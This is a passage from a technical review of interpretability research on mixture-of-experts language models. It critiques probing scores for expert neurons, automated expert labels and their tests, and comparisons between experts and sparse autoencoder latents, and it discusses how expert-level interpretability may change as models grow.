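Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before filtering them by expert, and they don't describe balancing them again afterwards. This could inflate the experts' scores, because the router's selection of tokens can raise a probe's score even if the expert's neurons add no information. Suppose the 5,000 tokens include 2,500 LaTeX superscripts, and one expert receives 500 of these and 50 other tokens. A classifier that always predicts "superscript", regardless of the neurons' activations, would then have a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95.

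Filtering makes sense because a neuron adds nothing to the residual stream on tokens that never reach its expert, so its response to them doesn't matter. The same reasoning also suggests scoring every neuron on all 5,000 tokens and counting its activation as zero wherever its expert doesn't run, as Yang and colleagues do when they join the experts of MoE-X into one layer. If a neuron in the example perfectly separates the 500 superscripts that reach its expert from the other 50 tokens that do, its filtered score is 1. On all 5,000 tokens, it misses 2,000 of the 2,500 superscripts, so its recall is 0.2 and its F1 score is 0.33.

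Properties do seem to be spread over experts. In an appendix, Herbst and colleagues counted, for each property and layer, the experts that scored at least 95 percent as high as the best expert. In OLMoE, dozens of the 64 experts in a layer can meet this threshold. Many experts may have their own neuron for numbers or nouns, which would help someone studying one expert but would not give the layer a single neuron per concept.

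The probes also test for only some kinds of polysemanticity. The LaTeX tokens come from scientific papers and the code tokens from GitHub. If the tokens without the property come from the same sources, a neuron that responds to both superscripts and French poetry would appear to respond only to superscripts, because the test contains hardly any French poetry.

### The best of a thousand experts

When scores are based on a single neuron, each dense layer and each expert contributes one candidate per property, the neuron with the largest difference in average activation. OLMo-1B therefore has 16 candidates per property and OLMoE has 1,024. The experts' scores are also noisier because each expert processes only a fraction of the test tokens.

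The table estimates how far luck alone could raise the best score, assuming that the router uses all experts equally, every candidate neuron is right 85 percent of the time, and the neurons' errors are independent.

| Model | Active fraction | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 16 | 1,250 | 0.87 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 313 | 0.90 |
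| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.98 |

Identical neurons would thus produce both the advantage over dense models and the trend with sparser routing. Real experts differ, so the effect of luck is probably smaller. If some experts have much better neurons than others, picking the best neuron finds a real difference, but it shows only that the model has a good neuron somewhere, not that its typical neuron is monosemantic.

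Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control for the number of candidates or for the router's filtering. One control would be to divide each dense layer into blocks the size of an expert and probe every block. Another would be to choose the best expert on one set of held-out tokens and report its score on a second set.

The trend also rests on few models. The plot has four levels of sparsity, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.25. These match the six mixtures if shared experts count as active, in which case three of the four levels represent one model each. Mixtral, the only model at 0.25, was also the only one that Herbst and colleagues ran with weights rounded to eight bits.

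OLMo-7B is a useful comparison because it uses more parameters per token than OLMoE and still doesn't match it. But OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons, each with fewer weights, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons produced more monosemantic ones in toy networks without routing, so the extra neurons might explain the result. The models in the other pairs differ more. Pythia-12b, the dense model paired with Mixtral, has ordinary neurons where Mixtral has gated ones, and in several pairs the two models come from different developers and were trained on different data.

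### A follow-up with balanced scores

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, applied the same kind of probe to 20 properties of a requested writing style or audience, such as whether the style was formal or casual. They compared OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral with dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. The mixtures again scored higher, including when the probe used only a single neuron.

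This study corrects one of the problems by using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tokens with and without the property, so always answering "yes" scores 0.5 however the router has sorted the tokens. Having about 50,000 tokens in each class also reduces the noise, although they come from only about 100 requests per class and are far from independent.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many candidate experts favours mixtures, especially with one neuron. They suggest that selecting experts on the test data and reporting test scores reduces this bias, but this increases it, because experts can then be selected for lucky test scores. They also note that the dense and mixture models were trained on different data. The two studies make it more likely that mixtures contain cleaner neurons for some properties, but they don't establish that sparse routing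 is the cause. No replication published by October 2026 appears to have controlled for the number of candidates.

### Clean neurons and mixed coordinates

Mankash and colleagues found that the output coordinates of a standard mixture were less specific than those of a dense model. This is consistent with the probing results, because what a neuron responds to doesn't determine the direction it writes in. Suppose one neuron responds only to French and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and another responds only to legal language and writes along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons are monosemantic, but each output coordinate changes for both French and legal language.

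Having more neurons can make the output coordinates more alike. Each layer of the standard mixture that Mankash and colleagues trained has 6,144 neurons, compared with 455 in their dense model, and every neuron can write to all 768 coordinates. Even if each neuron responds to fewer things, each coordinate receives output from about 13 times as many neurons over a long text. This is only a possible explanation, because Mankash and colleagues did not probe their models' hidden neurons, and Herbst and colleagues did not score output coordinates.

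### Labels for whole experts

After studying neurons, Herbst and colleagues studied whole experts. They took two million tokens from the Pile in 32-token snippets, each snippet from a different document. For each expert, they scored every snippet by the expert's largest weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, on any token in the snippet, and kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview received 20 of these snippets, with the expert's tokens marked, along with the three words that the expert promoted most at each peak. It wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert, then judged whether the label fitted 20 other snippets, ten from the expert's top 40 and ten on which other experts in the layer were active.

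Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, nearly 1,100 experts in total. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and the average was high in every layer. Qwen3 had the highest average, often above 0.9, and ERNIE's scores were slightly lower and more variable. They see this as further evidence for sparser routing and attribute ERNIE's lower scores to its denser routing. But ERNIE runs a slightly smaller fraction of its experts than OLMoE does, so these three models give little support for a trend.

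In two of the five published failures, the label described only part of what the expert did. One OLMoE expert was labelled "predicts achievement and overcoming verbs" because a few of its snippets contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail". It also promoted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label fitted only one of the ten test snippets. Another expert's label described the second half of abbreviations because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed "j" to "jungle" and "An" to "Answers".

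A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. One expert in OLMoE's tenth layer had the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter patterns common in such names, not their meaning. It also responds to the website name "GuruFocus.com".

### Trigger prompts

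Herbst and colleagues tested labels on new text, using ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 prompts per expert from the label alone, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. For an expert labelled as completing the terminology of role-playing games, one prompt was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with the target "mana".

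They calculated how much each expert in the layer directly added to the target word's score. On prompts written for the chosen expert, it was usually among the eight that added the most. On control prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't select it at all in 80 percent of cases.

OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so being among the top eight means little more than being selected by the router. If the load were even, each expert would run on 12.5 percent of tokens, so running on about 20 percent of the control prompts is close to chance. The router selected the expert far more often on matched prompts, which is good evidence that the labels predict some of the text on which an expert runs.

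Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they did not delete or change any expert. The calculation measures only an expert's direct effect on the next word and leaves out its effects through later layers. The prompts also test only whether text that fits the label activates the expert, so an expert for both games and car parts would pass with the label "games".

### The claim that experts perform tasks

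Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow operations, rather than specializing in subjects or detecting particular tokens. One expert completes chemical suffixes, another continues phrases after "and", and one in a late layer of Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Their clearest example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that promotes the closing brackets of LaTeX formulas, and the label for this expert had a perfect score.

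To measure this without labels, they grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar words, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. An expert's specialization score compares how its words are distributed across the clusters with the layer's average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They calculated it for the tokens an expert receives and for the words it promotes.

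| Expert's label | Words compared | 10 clusters | 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX closing brackets | received | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| | promoted | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | received | 0.028 | 0.102 |
| | promoted | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | received | 0.112 | 0.176 |
| | promoted | 0.033 | 0.130 |

An expert that promoted only words from one broad subject would have a high score with 10 clusters, so the low scores there are fair evidence against broad subject specialists. Herbst and colleagues take the higher scores with 5,000 clusters as evidence for narrow tasks, but an expert with many unrelated functions would produce the same pattern. For example, an expert might promote only words from a random selection of narrow clusters that together make up 45 percent of the layer's promoted words. Its score would be close to zero with 10 clusters. With 5,000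 it would be 0.35, the same as the bracket expert's.

The bracket expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the whole layer, which also casts doubt on the premise that the router sends each expert a related family of tokens. Herbst and colleagues say that this expert receives "all kinds of tokens". However, the scores ignore context, so the router could still be favoring commas in formulas over commas in novels.

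### What an expert does when it is less active

Lasy and colleagues argue instead that an expert handles an assortment of unrelated features. Both accounts can fit an expert's strongest outputs, because one of many functions may produce larger outputs than the others, but they differ on its weaker outputs. If the bracket expert has one task, on other tokens it should either do something similar or add almost nothing to the residual stream. If its functions are superposed, its moderate outputs should fall into several unrelated groups, each promoting different words.

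Herbst and colleagues' labels can't settle whether experts are easier to interpret than dense layers, because the snippets used to write and test them all come from the top 40 of about 62,500. If OLMoE used its experts evenly, each would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens, probably far more than a label such as "closing brackets" could cover.

Lasy and colleagues used descriptions based on an OLMoE expert's largest weighted outputs to predict where the expert runs, and the descriptions scored only 0.305. Their test is harder because 15 percent of the passages activated the expert, rather than half, but this explains only part of the drop. A judge who accepts 90 percent of the passages that activate the expert and 10 percent of the others would score 0.90 on balanced examples and 0.73 on theirs.

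This favours superposed specialization as an account of routing, but an expert might run on many tokens where its output is too small to matter. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and recommend treating labels as tentative summaries. A direct test would sample tokens from the whole range of an expert's weighted outputs, group them by the words the expert promotes, and measure how much of its total output fits the label. A lower score on weaker outputs would not be enough to reject the task account, because Islam and colleagues found such a decline for latents from a sparse crosscoder, whose labels scored 0.81 to 0.88 on the strongest activations but 0.63 to 0.70 overall.

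## Experts compared with sparse autoencoder latents

Experts and sparse autoencoder latents can both be used to explain what a layer adds to the residual stream. Experts are part of the model, so their outputs add up exactly to the layer's update, but the designer fixes their number and size before training. Researchers fit latents to a trained model and can use as many as they like, but the latents only approximate the update.

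### One prediction divided in two ways

In the toy layer from the first section, the update was (2.46, 1.08). Expert 1 supplied 0.73 × (3, 0) = (2.19, 0) and expert 3 supplied 0.27 × (1, 4) = (0.27, 1.08). Suppose this is the last layer of a model completing "A right angle is 90", and the score of the word "degrees" is the dot product of the residual stream with (1, 0.5). The layer then adds 2.46 + 0.54 = 3.00 to that score.

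An autoencoder might represent the same update with two latents. One, labeled "measurements", has direction (1, 0) and activation 1.3. The other, labeled "angles", has direction (0.8, 0.6) and activation 1.5. Together they give (2.5, 0.9), which leaves an error of (−0.04, 0.18).

| Units | Contributions to the score of "degrees" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.19 from expert 1, 0.81 from expert 3 | 3.00 |
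| Latents | 1.30 from "measurements", 1.65 from "angles", 0.05 from the error | 3.00 |

The experts account for the whole score, but if expert 1 also handles French and chess, knowing that it added 2.19 explains little. The latents are more informative here, and the autoencoder's error hardly matters. The error matters more for a word whose score depends only on the second coordinate. The layer adds 1.08 to that word's score, and 0.18 of that (17 percent) comes from the error, even though the error's squared length is only 0.5 percent of the update's.

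An exact sum also isn't enough to predict what would happen without one of the experts. If a researcher deletes expert 3 and leaves expert 1's routing weight at 0.73, the layer's contribution falls to 2.19. If the softmax runs again over expert 1 alone, its weight rises to 1 and it contributes 3.00, as much as both experts together did before.

The latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder describe a layer's output but not how the layer computed it, because the autoencoder reads the same vector that it reconstructs. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active latents. Each latent reads from the input and writes to the output, as a PEER expert does. Unlike a transcoder, which imitates an existing layer, PEER's experts make up the layer itself.

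### Performance with an autoencoder inserted

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model performs. Park and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, using published autoencoders with 65,000 latents, and Yang and colleagues did it with GPT-2 Small.

| Model and place of the autoencoder | Measure | Without | With |
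|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward output | average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.473 |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.337 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 8 | perplexity on OpenWebText | 22.83 | 31.60 |
| | perplexity on LAMBADA | 32.71 | 38.21 |
| | perplexity on WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 55.33 |
| | perplexity on WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 49.16 |

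Random guessing would average about 0.32 on these benchmarks, so Gemma 2 with residual-stream autoencoders has lost nearly all its ability to answer. With feed-forward autoencoders, it keeps about 60 percent of its margin above chance.

But the damage depends heavily on the setup. On MMLU, the feed-forward autoencoders lowered Gemma's accuracy by 10.7 points, while the 262,000-latent autoencoders in the deletion tests lowered it by only 3.9 points. The number of layers with an autoencoder probably matters too, because errors from each one carry into the next. The damage also varies with the text used, as GPT-2's perplexity rose by 38 percent on OpenWebText but by only 11 percent on the two WikiText collections.

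These tests measure faithfulness, or how well the latents preserve the information the model uses, but not whether a person can understand them. A random rotation of a layer's output preserves all of that information, but the resulting units are no easier to understand. Conversely, a dictionary of ten perfectly clear latents would ruin the model's predictions.

Yang and colleagues report that the autoencoder on their chess model preserves about 96 percent of performance, compared with 100 percent for MoE-X. MoE-X reaches 100 percent because they read the model's own neurons and replace nothing. A dense model explained by its own polysemantic neurons would also reach 100 percent.

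A fairer comparison is between the performance lost by adding an autoencoder and the performance lost by building the units into the model. The vertical version of Monet with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.006 below its dense counterpart on the same eight benchmarks, far less than the 0.098 that Gemma 2 lost with feed-forward autoencoders. However, Monet's loss is permanent, whereas a researcher can read an autoencoder's latents from a copy of the activations while the original model runs unchanged. When changing a latent, the researcher can add the reconstruction error back so that only the change affects the model's behavior. This removes the loss in performance, although the error remains unexplained.

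Park and colleagues also object that autoencoders train on different text than the model does. A concept that is rare in the autoencoder's text may get no latent, and the missing latent would be hard to notice.

### Specificity of coordinates and latents

Mankash and colleagues compared readability most carefully. They trained an autoencoder on the update of every feed-forward layer in their dense model and in MoWE, so the latents and the coordinates describe the same vectors. The autoencoders kept 38 latents per token, the number of coordinates MoWE's router selects. The same language model judged all the units, and specificity again corrected the raw score for vague descriptions.

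| Model | Units | Raw score | Borrowed description | Specificity | Variance missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0 |
| | latents | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 | 6.2 |
| MoWE | coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0 |
| | latents | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 | 0.3 |

MoWE's coordinates score slightly higher than the dense model's latents, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.070, so it is safer to call them about equally specific. This is still a good result for MoWE, because a reader needs only 768 labels per layer. The dense model's dictionary needs about 5,800, even after excluding the 52 percent of latents that never became active.

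The autoencoder improved the dense model's specificity by 0.114 without raising its raw score. The latents' descriptions fit their own examples no better than the coordinates' descriptions did, but they fit other units' examples much worse.

In MoWE, the autoencoder added only about 0.03, possibly because there was little structure left to extract. MoWE's update has at most 38 non-zero coordinates per token, and the autoencoder keeps 38 latents. It could therefore copy every update exactly using only 1,536 of its 12,288 latents, one for each coordinate and sign. Comparing the latents' directions with the coordinate axes would show to what extent the autoencoder reproduced MoWE's own units.

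MoWE's apparent advantage was larger in an earlier ten-layer experiment, but it depended on the random-rotation baseline. The dense model's latents had a higher raw score than MoWE's coordinates, 0.419 compared with 0.376. Mankash and colleagues subtracted from each the raw score of a random rotation, which was 0.264 for the dense model's coordinates and 0.119 for MoWE's. This left 0.155 for the latents and 0.257 for MoWE's coordinates.

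The type of autoencoder also matters. In the dense model's residual stream, latents from a TopK autoencoder had a specificity of 0.506, compared with 0.332 for latents from an autoencoder with an activation penalty. Random directions in the same residual stream scored 0.417. The gap of 0.174 between the two autoencoders is larger than the 0.148 by which MoWE's coordinates beat the dense model's, although the autoencoders also differed somewhat in how many latents they used per token. A claim that experts are easier to interpret than autoencoder latents should therefore specify the type of autoencoder.

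Mankash and colleagues did not train autoencoders on their standard mixture, which predicts text much better than MoWE. If latents from such an autoencoder were as specific as the dense model's, they would provide interpretable units without MoWE's higher loss.

### Comparisons with MoE-X

Yang and colleagues control for fewer differences in their comparisons. They score autoencoder latents from the residual stream, which also contains the output of attention and earlier layers, but for MoE-X they score the hidden neurons of one feed-forward layer. A latent could therefore score well for information that the feed-forward layer did not compute.

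In chess, an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a dense model reached a coverage of 0.45, and a dense model with feed-forward layers four times as wide reached 0.53. Yang and colleagues describe the total parameters as similar, but widening all eight layers adds about 50 million weights, and one autoencoder adds only about 4 million. The totals are closer if every layer has its own autoencoder, which would add about 34 million. The comparison involves no experts, so it supports wide layers in general.

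The advantage of MoE-X itself is less clear. Yang and colleagues report that it scores higher than the autoencoder when both have the same total number of parameters. In their main comparison, however, its coverage is 0.428, below the autoencoder's 0.45, though differences in training may explain this. Its coverage and reconstruction scores are also below those of the best autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues trained, but those were trained on a different chess model.

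Yang and colleagues conclude that MoE-X outperforms sparse autoencoders on ordinary text, but only the medium version did better than the autoencoder trained on the activations of GPT-2 Small. Comparing it with an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Medium, or on MoE-X itself, would have separated the effect of the type of unit from that of model size.

### Why neither kind of unit is definitive

A small dictionary might have one latent for angles, while a larger one might have separate latents for right angles, compass bearings and camera angles, and a still larger one might divide these again. This is called feature splitting. All three dictionaries can reconstruct the model's activations well, so the reconstructions don't show which one contains the model's real concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

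Experts avoid one form of this problem because a trained model has only one set of them. But that set depends partly on the designer's choice of N and m, and Ternovtsii and Bilak found that another training run can produce a different one. Experts are therefore no more a natural list of concepts than a dictionary of latents is.

Experts can also have no reconstruction error and still be polysemantic. This is true of PEER and Monet, which had lower coverage than an ordinary dense model in the chess comparison. If an expert responds to both angles and French, the only way to divide it without retraining the model is to analyse its activations, for example with an autoencoder.

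Experts and sparse autoencoder latents suit different purposes. Checking that an explanation leaves nothing out requires units that add up exactly, even if some lack clear labels, while someone looking for a particular concept may prefer a large dictionary and accept some error. Mankash and colleagues suggest combining the two, with MoWE's coordinates as fixed reference points and latents for finer descriptions.

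### Autoencoders with routers, and autoencoders for mixtures

Large dictionaries take a lot of compute because an autoencoder has to calculate every latent before keeping the strongest. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2025) address this in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* by splitting the dictionary into smaller ones, which they call experts, and adding a router to choose between them.

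For example, calculating 12,288 latents from a vector of 768 numbers takes 9.4 million multiplications. With 16 dictionaries of 768 latents each and a router that selects one, it takes about 0.6 million. However, if the router sends vectors containing the French feature to several dictionaries, each needs its own French latent, so the same feature may appear several times in the list of latents. The experts in such an autoencoder are part of the tool, so their presence doesn't show whether the model under study uses experts.

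Researchers can also train ordinary sparse autoencoders on mixture-of-experts models. Lasy and colleagues did this to describe what the routers of OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b respond to, and Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati trained a crosscoder to compare a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. Latents can be useful in these models because different experts may write the same feature on different tokens. A single latent for French can then be active on all these tokens, even if no single expert is. But the latent doesn't identify which expert produced the feature, so a full explanation needs both the latent and the active experts.

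### An attempt to build latents into the model

*Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to train a model whose experts already resemble autoencoder latents. The architecture builds on PEER and Monet. It first chooses among pools of experts, then selects up to 12 experts per layer for each token. The experts are rank-one, similar to those of Ternovtsii and Bilak.

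The main success reported is that the pools specialize without supervision, with some devoted to code, biomedical text or academic citations. The post gives no measurements for this. Its author also acknowledges three things that the project has not shown:

- that individual experts are monosemantic
- that what an expert has learned explains its effect on the model's behaviour
- that the design can compete with ordinary models at scale

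All the runs used models with fewer than a billion parameters and took less than a day on one or two GPUs. The author would want to see the design work with at least eight billion parameters before being confident that it scales. The evidence so far concerns broad subjects, which ordinary mixture-of-experts models can also separate to some extent.

A commenter raised the more basic problem that experts could represent concepts in combination. For example, one expert alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Training on next-token prediction rewards such combinations because they let a few experts represent more concepts. Sparse routing would then have moved superposition from single units to groups of units. The commenter suggested giving the layer a fixed target, as autoencoders have, or training the model to match a larger model's predictions. Matching predictions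 seems the weaker remedy because it constrains the final probabilities but not how the experts combine.

In reply, the author proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than chance predicts. That test could flag monosemantic experts and miss polysemantic ones. Experts for French and for cooking may both be monosemantic and still be active together often, because of French recipes. And if neither expert is active for a fourth animal, "fish", and all four animals are equally common, each expert is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time, exactly as chance predicts, although neither expert has a single meaning. A better test would be to read passages in which both experts are active and check whether both labels apply.

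### What neither unit explains

In "A right angle is 90", the experts at the last token can respond to the word "angle" only because attention has already carried information from that word. The path of four coordinates that Mankash and colleagues traced to "degrees" lies entirely at the last token, so it doesn't explain how the information got there. An autoencoder on the residual stream can show that information about angles has arrived, but its latents at one token don't contain the comparison between tokens that determines where attention gets its information.

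This leaves out much of the model. The formulas that Mankash and colleagues use to count computation imply that attention performs 56 percent of MoWE's multiplications per token at a text length of 1,024 tokens. The experts and their routers perform only 15 percent, and most of the rest turn the final vector into word scores. Mankash and colleagues suggest that attention could also write to separate coordinates. This would make its output easier to distinguish, but it would not explain why attention gives more weight to one word than another.

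## What happens to expert-level interpretability as models grow

Models designed to have monosemantic experts are far smaller than the models people use. The largest appears to be the 4.1-billion-parameter version of Monet, which Park and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 390 times as many parameters and was trained on 330 times as many tokens, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Researchers have examined ordinary mixture-of-experts models closer to that size, but often with less demanding tests.

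| Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Experts per layer | Unit judged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoWE | 274M / 104M | 10B | 768 | output coordinates | scored labels, interventions |
| MoE-X Medium | 1.8B / 0.56B | 10B | 8 | hidden neurons | scored labels |
| Monet | 1.4B / 1.4B | 100B | 262,144 | groups of pairs | deletions |
| Monet | 4.1B / 4.1B | 100B | 262,144 | pairs of parts | lists of top tokens |
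| OLMoE | 6.9B / 1B | 5T | 64 | neurons, whole experts | probes, scored labels |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B / 3B | – | 128 | neurons, whole experts | probes, scored labels |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B / – | – | – | one expert | boosting |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B / – | – | – | neurons, whole experts | contribution to answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B / 37B | – | 256 | sets of selected experts | overlap between word senses |

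Researchers rarely run their most demanding interpretability tests on their largest models. Park and colleagues ran their deletion tests on the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet and gave only examples from the largest version. Berges and colleagues trained PEER models on a trillion tokens but measured only how well those models predict text and answer questions.

### How current models are built

Current open models have many more experts than the ones researchers have labelled. *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (Kimi, 2026) describes a model that selects 16 of 896 experts per layer.

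| Model | Total / active parameters | Layers × routed experts | Routed experts in total | Selected per token | Active fraction | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B / 13B | 43 × 256 | 11,008 | 6 | 0.023 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B / 40B | 75 × 256 | 19,200 | 8 | 0.031 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T / 49B | 61 × 384 | 23,424 | 6 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 92 × 896 | 82,432 | 16 | 0.018 | 2 |

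The figures for GLM-5.3 come from its predecessors. The active parameter count is GLM-5's and the rest are GLM-5.2's, as collected in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. GLM-5.3's own public record, *GLM 5.3* (2026), gives the same model class and number of selected experts.

With an even load, an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs on 1.6 percent of tokens, compared with 12.5 percent in OLMoE. If a lower active fraction makes experts cleaner, as the probing results suggested, models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro should be easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues could not fit DeepSeek-V3 in memory, but they expected their findings to hold for it because its routing is about as sparse as that of the models they studied.

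That expectation assumes the active fraction matters most, but other things change too. Experts have become more numerous but not smaller. Those in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have 3,072 hidden neurons each, three times as many as in OLMoE. Kimi K3 also compresses the residual stream from 7,168 dimensions to 3,584 before passing it to the routed experts, which may force more features to overlap at their inputs.

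The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4 use hash routing, which assigns experts by a fixed function of the token's identity rather than a learned router. "Java" therefore goes to the same experts whether the text is about the island or the programming language, and words that share an expert may have nothing in common.

### Thousands of features per expert

The number of features probably grows with the model as well. Kimi K3 has seven times as many experts per layer as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each of its experts would represent a seventh as many features if a layer in each model represented the same number. If a Kimi K3 layer represents more than seven times as many features, each of its experts represents more features than one in Qwen3-30B-A3B, despite the sparser routing. Nobody has measured this, but a study of Qwen3-30B-A3B gives some idea of how much one expert can hold.

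Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents on the outputs of three of its layers and traced each latent back to the experts. They could do this because a latent's activation, before the cutoff, is a weighted sum of the layer's output plus an offset, and that output is the sum of the experts' contributions. In the toy layer from the first section, expert 1 contributed (2.19, 0) and expert 3 contributed (0.27, 1.08). A latent that reads only the first coordinate gets 2.19 from expert 1 and 0.27 from expert 3, or 89 and 11 percent of their sum.

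Zhuo and colleagues averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens, ignoring negative contributions, and counted an expert as dominant for a latent if its share was at least 20 percent. Between 57 and 62 percent of latents had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93 percent had one or two. These figures suggest that features mostly belong to particular experts, although the 20 percent threshold is easy to reach for latents that are rarely active. In one layer, the largest contributor to a latent on a given token supplied 51 percent on average, and the next supplied 19 percent. A latent active on only one token would therefore typically have one or two dominant experts regardless of what the routing had learned.

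In the reverse direction, the published percentages imply that an average expert dominates roughly 9,000 to 11,000 latents. The number depends on the dictionary's size, but it is far from one concept per expert.

GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 of these latents per expert in the middle layer studied, and for most experts the descriptions concentrated on a few themes. One expert has mostly latents for Java and Android, another for front-end web code, and a third for geography and weather. A theme can be useful to a reader even though it leaves out thousands of distinctions the expert makes.

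In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons contributing most to a layer's output differ by domain. They ranked neurons in six models of up to 35 billion parameters by the size of their weighted contributions, then compared the top 6.25 percent for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 percent.

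A domain's neurons were spread over many experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 21 of a layer's 128 experts (about 16 percent) held 83 percent of the neurons selected for just one domain. The corresponding share was 72 percent in OLMoE and 66 percent in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. The larger models seem to separate domains somewhat more clearly, but the models also differ in active fraction, training text and age.

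### Models above 100 billion parameters

Olson and colleagues made the most direct claim about size in the first version of their paper, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025). They found that meaning affected routing more in DeepSeek-R1 than in two Mixtral models. But DeepSeek-R1 also has 256 routed experts per layer, compared with eight in the Mixtral models, and was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that either difference could explain the result.

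They also looked for experts specialized in kinds of reasoning. They recorded 200,000 tokens while DeepSeek-R1 tried to operate a reactor in a text-based simulation, and trained an autoencoder on the vectors entering one layer's router. One latent was active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", which suggest doubt, and these tokens mostly went to the same few experts. Some agreement between the latent and the routing is expected, because both are computed from the same vectors. The most frequent tokens sent to three of those experts also included "reactor" and "microscope", so these experts did not handle only doubt.

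Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, intervened on ten models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-120B. They first estimated which tokens in mathematics questions most affected each model's loss. They then found the expert that ran often on mathematics, especially on those tokens, and tripled the router's weight for it. Accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions improved in every model, by 3 to 45 percent.

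Do and colleagues conclude that every model has at least one expert specific to mathematics. The gains from boosting the chosen expert show that it can help, but it might help on other subjects too. A token can also matter for the loss without being mathematical. Boosting an equally active expert with a low score would show how much the choice of expert matters. Do and colleagues also describe RICE, a method that boosts "thinking experts" in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and note that these experts vary considerably between domains and even between samples. This variation makes fixed labels for reasoning experts less promising.

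Shared experts are a clearer obstacle. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. For each answer, the researchers found the neurons with the largest direct effect on the scores of its words. They counted an expert as important for a task if it contained such neurons in at least 60 percent of the examples. In the models with shared experts, the ten experts that most often met this standard on MMLU were all shared. Shared experts run on every token, which gives them more opportunities to contribute but also makes them hard to label.

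According to the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each shared expert in Kimi K3 reads and writes the full residual stream, so it has twice as many weights as a routed expert. The two shared experts therefore make up a fifth of the expert weights used for each token.

Detailed analysis of very large open models is feasible. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports measurements and interventions in every layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it examines how the model uses its four parallel residual streams, not what its experts represent.

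### Whether later training changes the experts

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example to follow instructions. If this gave experts new roles, labels from the original model would be out of date. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive checkpoints of three open model families. The median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.84 to 0.94 during the initial training and above 0.99 during later training.

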